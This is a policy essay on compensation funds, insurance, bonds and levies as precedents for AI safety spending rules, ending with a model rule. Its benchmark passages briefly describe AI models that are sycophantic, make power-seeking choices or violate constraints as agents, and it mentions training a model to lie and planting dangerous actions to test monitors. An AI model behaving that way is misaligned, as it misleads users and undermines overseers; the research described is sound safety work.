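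The AI Safety Fund and the other grants that developers pay for today are research funds. The record of funds that pay for harm is still relevant because lawmakers could set one up for AI. Researchers who studied those funds could also count accidents, while most of the evidence on minimum spending requirements covers only what companies spent.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

In the 1980s, buried steel tanks at American gas stations were leaking fuel into groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate others for the damage. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states created funds to provide coverage.

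Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, describe how a typical fund worked. An owner paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and a tax of about one cent a gallon on motor fuel covered most of the fund's costs. When a tank leaked, the fund paid for the cleanup.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 and 1989. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

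The insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The insurer took 10% off for each of several extra protections, such as better leak detection, and added 10% to 20% after a leak.

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
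|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because new federal standards were forcing owners to close or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate, or about 400 fewer leaks a year. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided roughly $400 million in costs over eight years.

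About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest from the closure of leak-prone stations. At the surviving stations in Michigan, the number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level, while in Illinois it rose by 31%. Insurance prices help explain the difference. A Michigan station owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while spending the money a year sooner cost about $2,700. An Illinois owner faced the same cost but saved nothing on the fund's fee.

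This evidence comes from one policy change in one state. Michigan started with the most leaks and the oldest tanks, so some of the difference may be catching up. But its leak rate dropped below Illinois's in most years, which catching up alone wouldn't explain. Owners might also have hidden leaks from their new insurers. Yin and colleagues consider this unlikely because the fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the soil whenever an owner removed a tank.

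*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) also finds that insurance reduced leaks, and explains why two familiar policies fell short. Fines after a leak do little to deter a small firm that can declare bankruptcy. Rules requiring good maintenance do little if the regulator can't inspect every station, whereas checking that a station has insurance is easy. Being easy to check would be less of an advantage for AI, where a regulator has only a few frontier developers to watch.

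Under the state funds' safety conditions, owners were supposed to meet the federal technical standards, and some states could limit payment to those who didn't. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Yin and colleagues that states did not necessarily use this power. Owners and legislators had come to see the money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have left the fuel in the ground. A compensation fund for AI would have the same problem if it tried to punish careless developers by refusing to pay their victims.

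Michigan also kept collecting its fuel charge of seven-eighths of a cent a gallon after 1995, when it repealed the program the charge funded, according to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013).

### What an owner saves by being careful

Suppose a leak costs $100,000 and a station has a 5% chance of one each year. A safeguard that costs $1,500 a year would cut the chance to 2%. It would prevent $3,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth having. But whether an owner who cares only about money buys it depends on who would pay for the leak.

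| Who pays for a leak | What the safeguard saves the owner each year | Does the owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, who can pay in full | $3,000 | Yes |
| The owner, who has only $20,000 | $600 | No |
| A fund with a flat fee | $0 | No |
| A fund with a flat fee and a $10,000 deductible | $300 | No |
| A fund with a flat fee that recovers 80% of its costs from the owner | $2,400 | Yes |
| An insurer whose premium matches the risk | $3,000 | Yes |

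The insurer in the last row has to know that the safeguard works and that the owner has installed it. The fund that recovers its costs doesn't need this information in advance, but the owner must still be able to pay when billed.

A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the insured firm pays itself. Like recovery, it doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk beforehand, but it has to be large to change behavior. In this example, the owner would buy the safeguard only if the deductible were more than $50,000. An owner who owes that much may delay the cleanup or dispute the bill.

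American tank rules require the insurer to pay the whole cost of a cleanup and then collect the deductible from the owner (EPA, 2011). The cleanup can start at once, and the owner still bears part of the cost.

Private insurance has its own weaknesses. The EPA examined 25 tank policies from 12 insurers and found terms that could leave an owner without cover. Policies often exclude leaks that began before a certain date, but it may be hard to establish when a leak began if fuel has been seeping into the soil for years. Three of the insurers stopped covering tanks that were temporarily out of use, although federal rules required owners to keep them covered. Insuring AI would raise similar questions about timing, for example if someone stole a model's weights one year and used them to cause harm three years later.

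### Texas drillers who could walk away

Insurance can also make up for a firm's lack of assets. A small oil company may have enough money to drill a well but not to cover a serious accident or plug the well at the end of its life, and it can escape those costs through bankruptcy.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds. A bond is a financial firm's promise to pay up to a set amount if the producer doesn't meet its obligations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of a bond depended on the producer's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record. A producer with few assets and many past violations therefore had to pay more or close.

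The bond requirement applied to each firm when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose a later one. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms that didn't yet need them.

Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

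Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the number of wells departing firms abandoned without plugging fell by 65% per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25% per lease. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are less certain because he could not reliably match the accidents to individual firms.

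As in Michigan, part of the improvement came from removing the worst operators rather than making everyone more careful. Large drillers' violations hardly changed, presumably because they had enough assets that they already worried about having to pay for damage.

For ordinary harms, the richest AI developers resemble those large drillers. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a $1 billion accident, so a bond of that size would add little to its incentives. But in a catastrophe that cost several hundred billion dollars, even Anthropic would resemble a small driller, because it could not pay for all the damage.

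The Texas bonds were also small compared with the costs they were supposed to cover. After the oil bankruptcies of 2020, the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* put the bond for a company with 100 or more wells at $250,000, and the cost of plugging one well at $20,000 to $40,000. If a company abandoned 100 wells, plugging them would cost at least $2 million, and its bond would cover at most an eighth of that. Ho finds in *Managing Environmental Liability* that in 11 of 13 states, bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

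A company can also pass its obligations to someone less able to meet them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) finds that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue, and that new owners are less likely to plug them. In April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 abandoned wells without a solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch. The state has had a plugging program, partly funded by producers' fees, since the 1980s (Mother Jones, 2025). The bond rule evidently reduced the problem without solving it. An AI developer could try something similar by putting a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets.

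Evidence from China also favors compulsory insurance, but it is less clear why violations fell. The city of Shenzhen required electroplating and circuit-board manufacturers to insure against pollution. *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026) compares these manufacturers with other industries and with a neighboring city, and finds that their environmental violations fell by 72%. However, only about half of the firms bought the insurance. If insured and uninsured firms had started with equally bad records, violations would have fallen by only about 50% even if every insured firm had stopped violating the rules. Either the worst offenders bought the insurance, or something else, such as closer attention from regulators, also made firms more careful.

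### A fund that sends the polluter a bill

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for federal responses to oil spills and for some of the damage, but leaves the spiller liable. The EPA first tries to make the responsible company pay. If nobody knows who spilled the oil, or the company refuses to pay, the fund can provide up to $1 billion for one incident. The government can then recover the money from the company. That money goes back into the fund, along with any fines.

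Most of the fund's income came from a tax of 9 cents a barrel, which was the same for careful and careless companies. A refinery that received 10 million barrels would owe $900,000 whether or not its suppliers had ever had a spill. On its own, this tax would give companies no more reason to prevent spills than Michigan's flat fee gave gas stations. Companies still have a reason to prevent them because paying the tax doesn't release them from liability.

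That incentive is weaker for very large spills. US law caps what many spillers owe, unless they were grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, and the fund can cover claims above the cap. A company therefore has less reason to prevent damage that others would pay for. The fund's effect on the number of spills is hard to measure because it covers the whole country, leaving no state without it for comparison.

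The fund is much better funded than the tank funds were. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, largely because of the tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The IRS has confirmed that the tax expired at the end of 2025, and The Tax Adviser still treated it as expired in June 2026. Companies remain liable for their spills even while they pay nothing into the fund, so this levy is separate from that obligation.

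### Britain's gambling levy

A fund for research and treatment doesn't pay a company's damages, so it can't weaken the company's incentive to prevent harm as directly as a fund that does. British gambling companies have long given money to study and treat gambling addiction. Their licenses required an annual contribution but let them choose the amount, and the government complained that some paid as little as £1.

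The UK Government's *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) replaced these contributions with a compulsory levy in April 2025. Ministers wanted larger and steadier funding, and they wanted research and prevention to be independent of the industry.

The levy is 0.1% to 1.1% of what a company keeps after paying out winnings, and most online operators pay the highest rate. Public Gaming reports that a company that doesn't pay can lose its license. The levy raised £120 million in its first year, about 83% of it from online gambling, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025).

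Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* reports that the government promised the industry would have no say over the research money. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the levy, while the culture department sets the rates and overall direction. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency, runs the research program. Its share of the first year's money is about £24 million, and ministers expected it to launch a center to coordinate the research in April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

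Part of the levy's £120 million replaces money that companies were already giving. The Gambling Commission dropped its requirement for annual contributions on March 31, 2025, just before the levy began, so companies no longer had to give anything beyond the levy. If they had been giving, say, £50 million a year, the levy would add £70 million. The government accepted this because it wanted the levy to replace the old system.

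The gambling levy does little to make a company treat its customers better. If an online casino stops an addicted customer from losing another £1,000, it saves £11 in levy but loses the other £989. The higher rates for online gambling partly reflect its greater risks, but two online casinos pay the same rate even if one is much more careful. The obligation to protect customers comes from other license conditions, such as the requirement to step in when someone shows signs of harm, and these remain in force under the levy.

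So far, the government has collected more than the £100 million it predicted and has taken control of the money from the companies. It is too early to know whether the research will be better or whether fewer people will become addicted. Finding out whether casinos now do less to protect their own customers would require records of how often they stepped in before and after April 2025.

### Tobacco's research council

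A notorious industry research fund began in 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies placed a full-page advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, saying they accepted responsibility for people's health and would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They did not promise to change their cigarettes or warn smokers.

The fund later became the Council for Tobacco Research, and it supported many respected scientists over four decades. A scientific advisory board reviewed the ordinary grants, and much of the money went to basic biology that had little to do with whether cigarettes were dangerous. The industry's lawyers chose other projects without the board's review, partly because those projects could help the companies in court. Meanwhile, the companies cited the need for more research as a reason to treat the danger as unproven. The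 council closed under the companies' 1998 settlement with the states, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking.

This is the clearest case of safety spending replacing a safety obligation. The companies had a duty to warn their customers honestly, and the research fund helped them look responsible for decades without doing so. The quality of the individual grants did not prevent this, because the companies relied on the fund's existence rather than its findings.

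Industry money can also affect research findings. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke harms health. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with 10 of the other 75. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for the articles' quality, topic and peer review status.

These numbers don't show how many authors changed their minds for money, because the industry could have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. The published literature would be misleading in either case, but rules against pressuring grantees wouldn't prevent this kind of selection. Having someone other than the industry choose the researchers, as Britain now does for gambling, would help more.

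The effect is much weaker in other fields. Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined studies of drug and medical device research, and found that trials with industry sponsors reported favorable results 27% more often than other trials and reached favorable conclusions 34% more often. Standard checks for bias in how researchers ran the trials did not explain the gap. It could come from what the companies chose to test, such as a new drug against a weak competitor.

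The AI Safety Fund resembles the tobacco council in that the developers' own association now manages it. Unlike the tobacco companies, though, the developers openly say that their products could be dangerous, and the fund's grantees have published unwelcome findings. The warning from the tobacco case applies most directly to a developer that points to the research it supports when asked to delay a release.

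### Insuring AI without a loss record

Firms that paid into a pool still had good reasons to be careful when they bore the cost of their own accidents through a premium, a deductible or a later bill, and when they or an insurer had enough money to pay it. A flat fee weakened those reasons if the fund could not recover money from the firm responsible. For research funds, it mattered more whether the payers controlled the work and whether a regulator could still demand changes to the product. Britain has kept its research fund separate from product regulation since 2025. American cigarette companies funded research for decades while there was very little regulation of cigarettes.

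Risk-based insurance premiums have the best evidence behind them of these arrangements, but they are the hardest to copy for AI because they depend on records of past losses. Car insurers have data on millions of accidents, while frontier AI has a handful of developers, a short list of serious incidents and no catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 addresses. An insurer could offer a discount to a developer that lets outsiders test its models, but it has no data to show whether the discount should be 5% or 50%. If it guesses, it may reward developers for precautions that don't work.

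Insurers once faced a similar problem with fuel tanks, which *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* grouped with earthquakes as risks for which experts were unsure of both the probability and the size of a loss. Insurers eventually learned to price the tanks, but they had many similar tanks to learn from. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana alone had about 236,000 on record, and steel corrodes in much the same way from one decade to the next. A new AI model can differ greatly from the one it replaced a few months earlier, so even a growing record of incidents may be of little use in predicting losses from the next release.

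Deductibles and recovery need much less information, but they do require a court or a fund to establish afterward which developer's model caused the harm. That could be difficult if, for example, a criminal had used several models, or a copy with no record of its use. If the developer can afford the loss, a fund that pays victims and then bills the developer would keep the developer's obligation intact. Larger losses would still require direct rules about what the developer may build and release.

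## How to define, check and write a safety spending rule

About a quarter of the research spending that Chinese manufacturers reported to get a tax cut was relabeled spending on other things, and AI developers could probably relabel a larger share. Lawmakers who want to require a minimum level of safety spending must therefore first define what counts.

### What counts as safety work

Two questions are enough to classify most borderline cases. The first is whether the work also makes models more capable, since the spending may then speed up the danger it is meant to reduce. The second is whether the developer would do the work anyway to sell its product, since counting it would then add nothing to what the developer already does.

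| Work | Does it also advance capability? | Would a developer do it anyway? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Yes | Yes, because customers pay for it | Leave out |
| Protecting model weights and company networks | Hardly | Largely, to protect trade secrets | Count only what goes beyond normal business security |
| Training models to find software flaws for defenders | Yes, and the same skill helps attackers | Increasingly, as a product | Leave out |
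| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | A little, since the logs reveal errors that engineers can fix | Partly | Count the part that looks for dangerous actions |
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer) | Sometimes | Less often | Count if the developer publishes it |
| Content moderation | Hardly | Mostly, to keep users and obey existing law | Leave out, except for severe harms such as weapons |

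The total should also exclude tests that a law already requires, because otherwise the spending floor may not lead to any new safety work. The developer can report those tests separately.

A definition can also be too strict. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how the text a model learns from shapes its behavior, points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and reduces capability only slightly. If a regulator refused to count spending on any method that engineers found useful, researchers would have a reason to avoid the methods most likely to reach real products. A better test is whether the developer would have paid for the research without the rule.

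The rule should also favor safety research that companies are unlikely to fund on their own. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies have little reason to look for, or publicize, findings that could hurt sales of products already on the market. A study of how a popular chatbot affects vulnerable users is therefore a better candidate for required spending than another technique for making the chatbot polite.

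Many projects will serve safety and capability at once. Anthropic counted work that advanced both equally as capability work, which is a good default for a legal rule because developers then gain nothing from doubtful cases. Gan's model suggests that regulators should put real effort into finding out whether safety work also advances capability. Knowing this eliminates the extra risk of almost 6 percentage points that a regulator can cause by fixing compute shares in advance, while knowing whether safety work is unusually unproductive doesn't reduce that risk at all. The information helps because safety work that advances capability delays development less, so the rule harms customers less and the regulator could have required more safety work.

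### What benchmarks can settle

A regulator might prefer to judge research by its results, counting any work that raises a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard test). *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), showed how this could go wrong. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

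| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's views back | −67% |

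A developer could probably improve its scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench just by training a bigger model, and present the improvement as safety progress. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a reduction in it is much more likely to come from deliberate work.

These correlations compare different models, so they don't show what a particular technique does. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score follows accuracy almost exactly across many models, but it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare two methods on one model. A regulator who doubted a developer's claim could therefore ask for safety and capability scores from the same model with and without the new technique.

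Later studies have mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, more capable models generally behaved more safely. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, found almost no such benefit within model families. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the newer model misbehaved less than its predecessor in five of nine product families and more in the other four.

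The choice of scoring method can matter as much as the choice of test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models on the official score. If the score were instead the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones, the program would get 50%, no better than random guessing. Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in quite different orders, so a developer free to choose its own benchmark could easily find one that makes its model look good.

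Safety work may still be distinguishable from general capability work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general gains in capability would predict. But a law that listed approved benchmarks would soon be out of date. Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to a developer's effort. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design a weapon.

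Safety research can also be dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making models do what their operators want would also make them better tools for malicious operators. It recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of this risk. A spending rule could require the same assessment, in a page or two, for each large project that a developer wants to count toward its required spending.

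### Money, staff or compute

Money is the most familiar unit, and auditors can match outside purchases to invoices and salaries to payroll. Compute is harder to value, because a company that uses its own chips sets the price it charges itself. Suppose a safety team uses 10 million chip-hours that cost the company $2 each. The company could report $20 million of safety spending at cost, or $50 million at a market rental price of $5 per chip-hour, for the same research. A rule in dollars would have to use one price for all the company's research compute.

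Counting staff avoids this problem but creates others. Payroll records can confirm that a developer employs an engineer, but not how much of her time she spends on safety. Headcount also becomes a weaker measure of safety effort as AI agents do more of the research.

Compute is often the scarcest resource, so a compute floor is the hardest to meet with spare cash. But it can undercount safety work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't represent the whole effort. A team that designs an emergency shutdown procedure, for example, may need hardly any compute. A compute floor by itself would push developers toward the safety projects that use the most compute.

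| Unit | What auditors can check | What cloud providers or chips can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Invoices and salaries | Bills for rented compute | The company sets its own internal prices |
| Staff | Payroll and job descriptions | Nothing useful | People do mixed work, and AI agents do more of it |
| Compute | Job labels, code and results | Total use, and often whether a job is training | Chip records don't reveal a job's purpose |

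Chips could provide good evidence of how much computing took place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would meter their own activity and sign the reports with a key unique to each device, which would make the figures hard to fake. It is also partly possible to tell types of work apart. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running a finished one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tries to do the same with readings that chips already report. It uses 93 training jobs, 59 of which the researchers had disguised as something else.

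Safety research involves both training and running models. A team might train a model to lie and then run it thousands of times to test whether a lie detector can detect the lies. This could look just like product development in the chip records.

A developer would find it harder to hide work if it had to account for all its computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which a data center's operator declares and proves each use of its chips, and inspectors compare the total with the center's capacity. However, a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10²⁵ because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory. If a safety floor gave developers credit for the larger figure, they would have less reason to write efficient code for safety experiments.

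Auditors would still have to judge what each job was for, but they would not need to check many. Suppose a tenth of the compute labeled as safety were really used for something else. If auditors picked 50 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, the sample would include at least one mislabeled job 99.5% of the time. Even if they recognized only half the false labels they saw, they would catch at least one 92% of the time. The hard part is finding auditors who can recognize a false label at all. The California plan Wiblin describes would help by requiring companies to prove that they had complied, instead of requiring evaluators to prove that they hadn't.

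Developers would also need better records. Since Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool, a rule should require staff to label each job when they start it, not months later. If published research earns credit, the law should name one public register for it, because a count can miss work published in scattered places. For example, a reader of Finke's count of safety publications pointed out that it seemed to miss the posts that Anthropic puts only on a separate alignment site.

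Better verification hardware will take time. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) recommended that government and industry build test facilities for verification technology and a fully verifiable data center. Until those exist, a spending rule will have to rely mainly on people with access to the company's code and staff.

### Keeping existing effort in place

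India's most generous companies cut their giving once the law set a minimum. A maintenance-of-effort clause is meant to prevent such cuts by forbidding a payer to spend less than before. American education law has long had such clauses. Under the main federal program for schools in poor areas, state and local spending must generally be at least 90% of the previous year's level, or a district risks losing part of its grant.

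These clauses don't stop all crowding out. In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004), the economist Nora Gordon studied districts whose grants changed when new census data came out, and found that local governments had offset much of the change within three years. Under a 90% rule, a payer could cut its spending by 10% every year and be down to 59% of the original amount after five years. It could also let its spending grow more slowly than it otherwise would have.

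Budget growth is the bigger problem for AI. Suppose a developer spends $300 million of a $3 billion research budget on safety, and the budget doubles. If the clause protects the dollar amount, the developer can keep spending $300 million on safety while the share falls from 10% to 5%. The clause should therefore protect the share. A share of compute would be even better because chip prices wouldn't affect it.

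A maintenance-of-effort rule can also discourage developers from raising their safety spending, since a developer that tries a large safety budget for one year may have to match it every year after. Basing the requirement on average spending over several years reduces this risk, and the regulator could allow exceptions for one-time projects. The average should include years before lawmakers proposed the rule, so that developers can't lower their baseline while a bill is pending.

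### Unspent money and outside grants

California's utility regulator has required a one-way balancing account for some programs, including tree trimming near power lines. The account is meant to stop a utility from collecting money for safety and using it for something else, as an audit said Pacific Gas and Electric had done. The utility records what customers pay for the program and what it spends. Shareholders cover any overspending, and any unspent money goes back to customers, so the company gains nothing by skipping the work.

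AI developers don't collect a separate safety charge, so a refund would have no obvious recipient. The money could go to an independent safety fund instead. A developer that fell short on compute would pay the market price of the missing chip-hours.

A strict annual deadline for safety spending might encourage waste. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week. Technology projects bought that week were of lower quality. The Justice Department could carry some unspent technology money into the next year, and the quality of its year-end projects did not drop. A safety rule could give developers an extra year to spend the required amount.

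Outside grants need a separate limit because a developer might otherwise meet the whole spending floor by funding outside work, without doing anything more to make its own models safe. California's carbon market faced a similar problem. It lets companies cover some of their emissions with offsets, which pay for reductions elsewhere, but it limits offsets to 4% of what a company owes for 2021 to 2025 and 6% for later years. Companies therefore have to cut most of their emissions or cover them with permits.

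A rule for AI could split a 10% requirement into 8% for work on the developer's own systems and 2% for an outside fund, with spending on one not counting toward the other. Developers would lose some flexibility. For example, a new developer with a small safety team might get better research by paying a university, but the rule wouldn't let it substitute that for its own work.

### Payment that discharges no duty

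The rule should state that payment satisfies no other duty and gives no protection from liability, because a developer that has paid what the law requires will be tempted to say that it has done its part. The US Consumer Product Safety Act is a clear precedent. Under that Act, a company that complies with a federal product safety rule can still be liable under state law.

A clause saying that meeting the spending rule doesn't exempt a developer from liability needs careful wording. US vehicle safety law has a similar clause, which says that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag, because the federal standard had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. An AI developer could similarly argue that lawmakers set a percentage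 and left developers to choose which tests to run. The clause should explicitly rule out that argument. It should also stop the developer from using its total spending as evidence of reasonable care, since a large budget doesn't show that it took the particular precaution at issue.

A copyright proposal by Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral, would instead protect developers from liability for training on material accessible online in exchange for a levy. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, he called in 2026 for the levy to apply to the revenue of every company that sells or runs AI models commercially in Europe, including foreign ones. The money would go to a central fund for new content and the cultural sector.

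Mensch says the fund would "complement, not crowd out" direct deals between creators and AI companies. That is plausible for uses beyond training, where he wants licensing to expand. For training, a developer that already has legal protection would have much less reason to buy a license. The levy would depend on revenue, not copying, so a developer that used only licensed books would pay as much as one with the same revenue that copied books without licenses. Individual creators would receive no payment for the use of their work.

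The trade is easier to defend for copyright than for catastrophic harm. Money can make up for lost income, negotiating with millions of rights holders is expensive, and Mensch argues that the current system for opting out of training doesn't work. Still, the European Parliament that month rejected a global license in return for a flat fee, and recommended fair payment for the use of copyrighted work, including past use.

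### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from some legal claims if it meets certain conditions. Early drafts of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have protected a developer in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified its model. Since 2018, Ohio's safe harbor for data security has given companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity program a defense against some claims after a data breach.

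There is a reasonable case for safe harbors. Nobody yet knows what courts will consider reasonable care for a frontier model, so developers can't be sure which precautions will protect them. Jurors who know a disaster happened may also judge a sensible decision too harshly. A safe harbor with clear conditions lets a developer plan and gives it a reason to accept inspections it could otherwise refuse.

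A safe harbor's effect on safety depends on how demanding its conditions are. For example, the developer from the economic models spends about $230 million on testing and still expects to pay $100 million for harm, a total of $330 million. A safe harbor could free it from paying for harm if it does a set amount of testing.

| Testing required for protection | Does the developer accept? | Testing it does | Expected harm |
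|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Yes | $100 million | $368 million |
| $230 million | Yes | $230 million | $100 million |
| $300 million | Yes | $300 million | $50 million |
| $400 million | No | $230 million | $100 million |

A safe harbor with weak conditions more than triples the expected harm, while one with demanding conditions halves it. The developer ignores any offer that costs more than the $330 million it already expects to pay. Even with the best conditions in the table, victims would bear the remaining $50 million of harm unless insurance or a fund compensated them.

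The good results depend on the developer doing $300 million of useful testing. If the safe harbor only required the developer to spend $300 million on anything that counts as safety, the developer could choose whatever helped its products most and still escape liability. The safe harbor should therefore depend on specific precautions that a state-assigned certifier has verified.

### Who runs the fund

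The developers' own association now runs the AI Safety Fund, and lawyers for the tobacco companies picked some of their research council's projects. The Health Effects Institute, an American organization that studies air pollution, has a better structure. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry each provide about half of its core funding, but neither controls its board or its choice of research. Its reanalysis of two major studies, published in 2000, confirmed a link between fine particles in the air and higher death rates, which strengthened the case for stricter air standards.

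An AI fund should also receive its money by a fixed formula, so that a developer can't threaten to give less after an embarrassing finding. Independence is of little use to grantees who can't study the models, so the rule should require developers to give them secure access to current models, including those in internal use.

### Results as well as spending

American insurers met their spending floor without delivering the lower premiums that Congress wanted. To avoid a similar outcome, lawmakers can require specific results alongside the spending. After the San Bruno explosion, for example, California's utility regulator ordered gas companies to pressure-test or replace transmission pipes that had no adequate test record.

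*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the federal government set minimum standards for AI developers' safety frameworks. The standards would cover weapons such as biological and chemical ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Government examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices. If the government and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or release would stop until they settled the disagreement.

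ARI's plan would also let the government relax a technical requirement as safety methods improved, but not in a way that reduced the public's margin of safety. Once there were enough qualified private verifiers, two would examine each developer in each area. The developer would choose one and the government would assign the other. The plan doesn't require any particular level of safety spending. It uses a threshold of $100 million a year in training spending only to decide which developers it covers.

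Standards like these work best for dangers people already know how to test for. For example, an examiner could plant dangerous actions among an AI agent's ordinary ones and require the company's monitor to catch 95% of them. Nobody can write such a test for a danger that researchers don't yet understand, but a spending floor can pay for the research needed to develop the test.

### A model rule

The following version combines these choices. The percentages are placeholders, since the right ones would depend on what developers already spend.

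1. Safety work means work whose main purpose is to find, prevent or limit severe harm from AI models. It excludes work that another law requires, work that the developer would do anyway for commercial reasons, and work that advances capability at least as much as safety.
2. Each year a developer must use at least 8% of its research compute for safety work on its own systems, and pay 2% of its research spending into an independent fund. Neither counts toward the other.
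3. A developer may not let its safety share of compute fall below 90% of its average over the three years before lawmakers proposed this rule, unless the regulator agrees.
4. A developer has one extra year to use any safety compute it still owes. After that, it must pay the market price of the shortfall into the fund.
5. No developer may appoint or pay a member of the fund's board, choose its grantees or block publication of their results, except to protect security-sensitive details. Developers must give grantees secure access to current models.
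6. Staff must label each computing job when they start it. Auditors assigned by the regulator check a random sample, and the developer must prove that its labels are correct.
7. Compliance with this rule satisfies no other duty. It is not a defense to any claim, and a developer may not use its total safety spending as evidence of reasonable care.
8. Whatever it spends, a developer must meet the regulator's standards for testing, security, monitoring and release.

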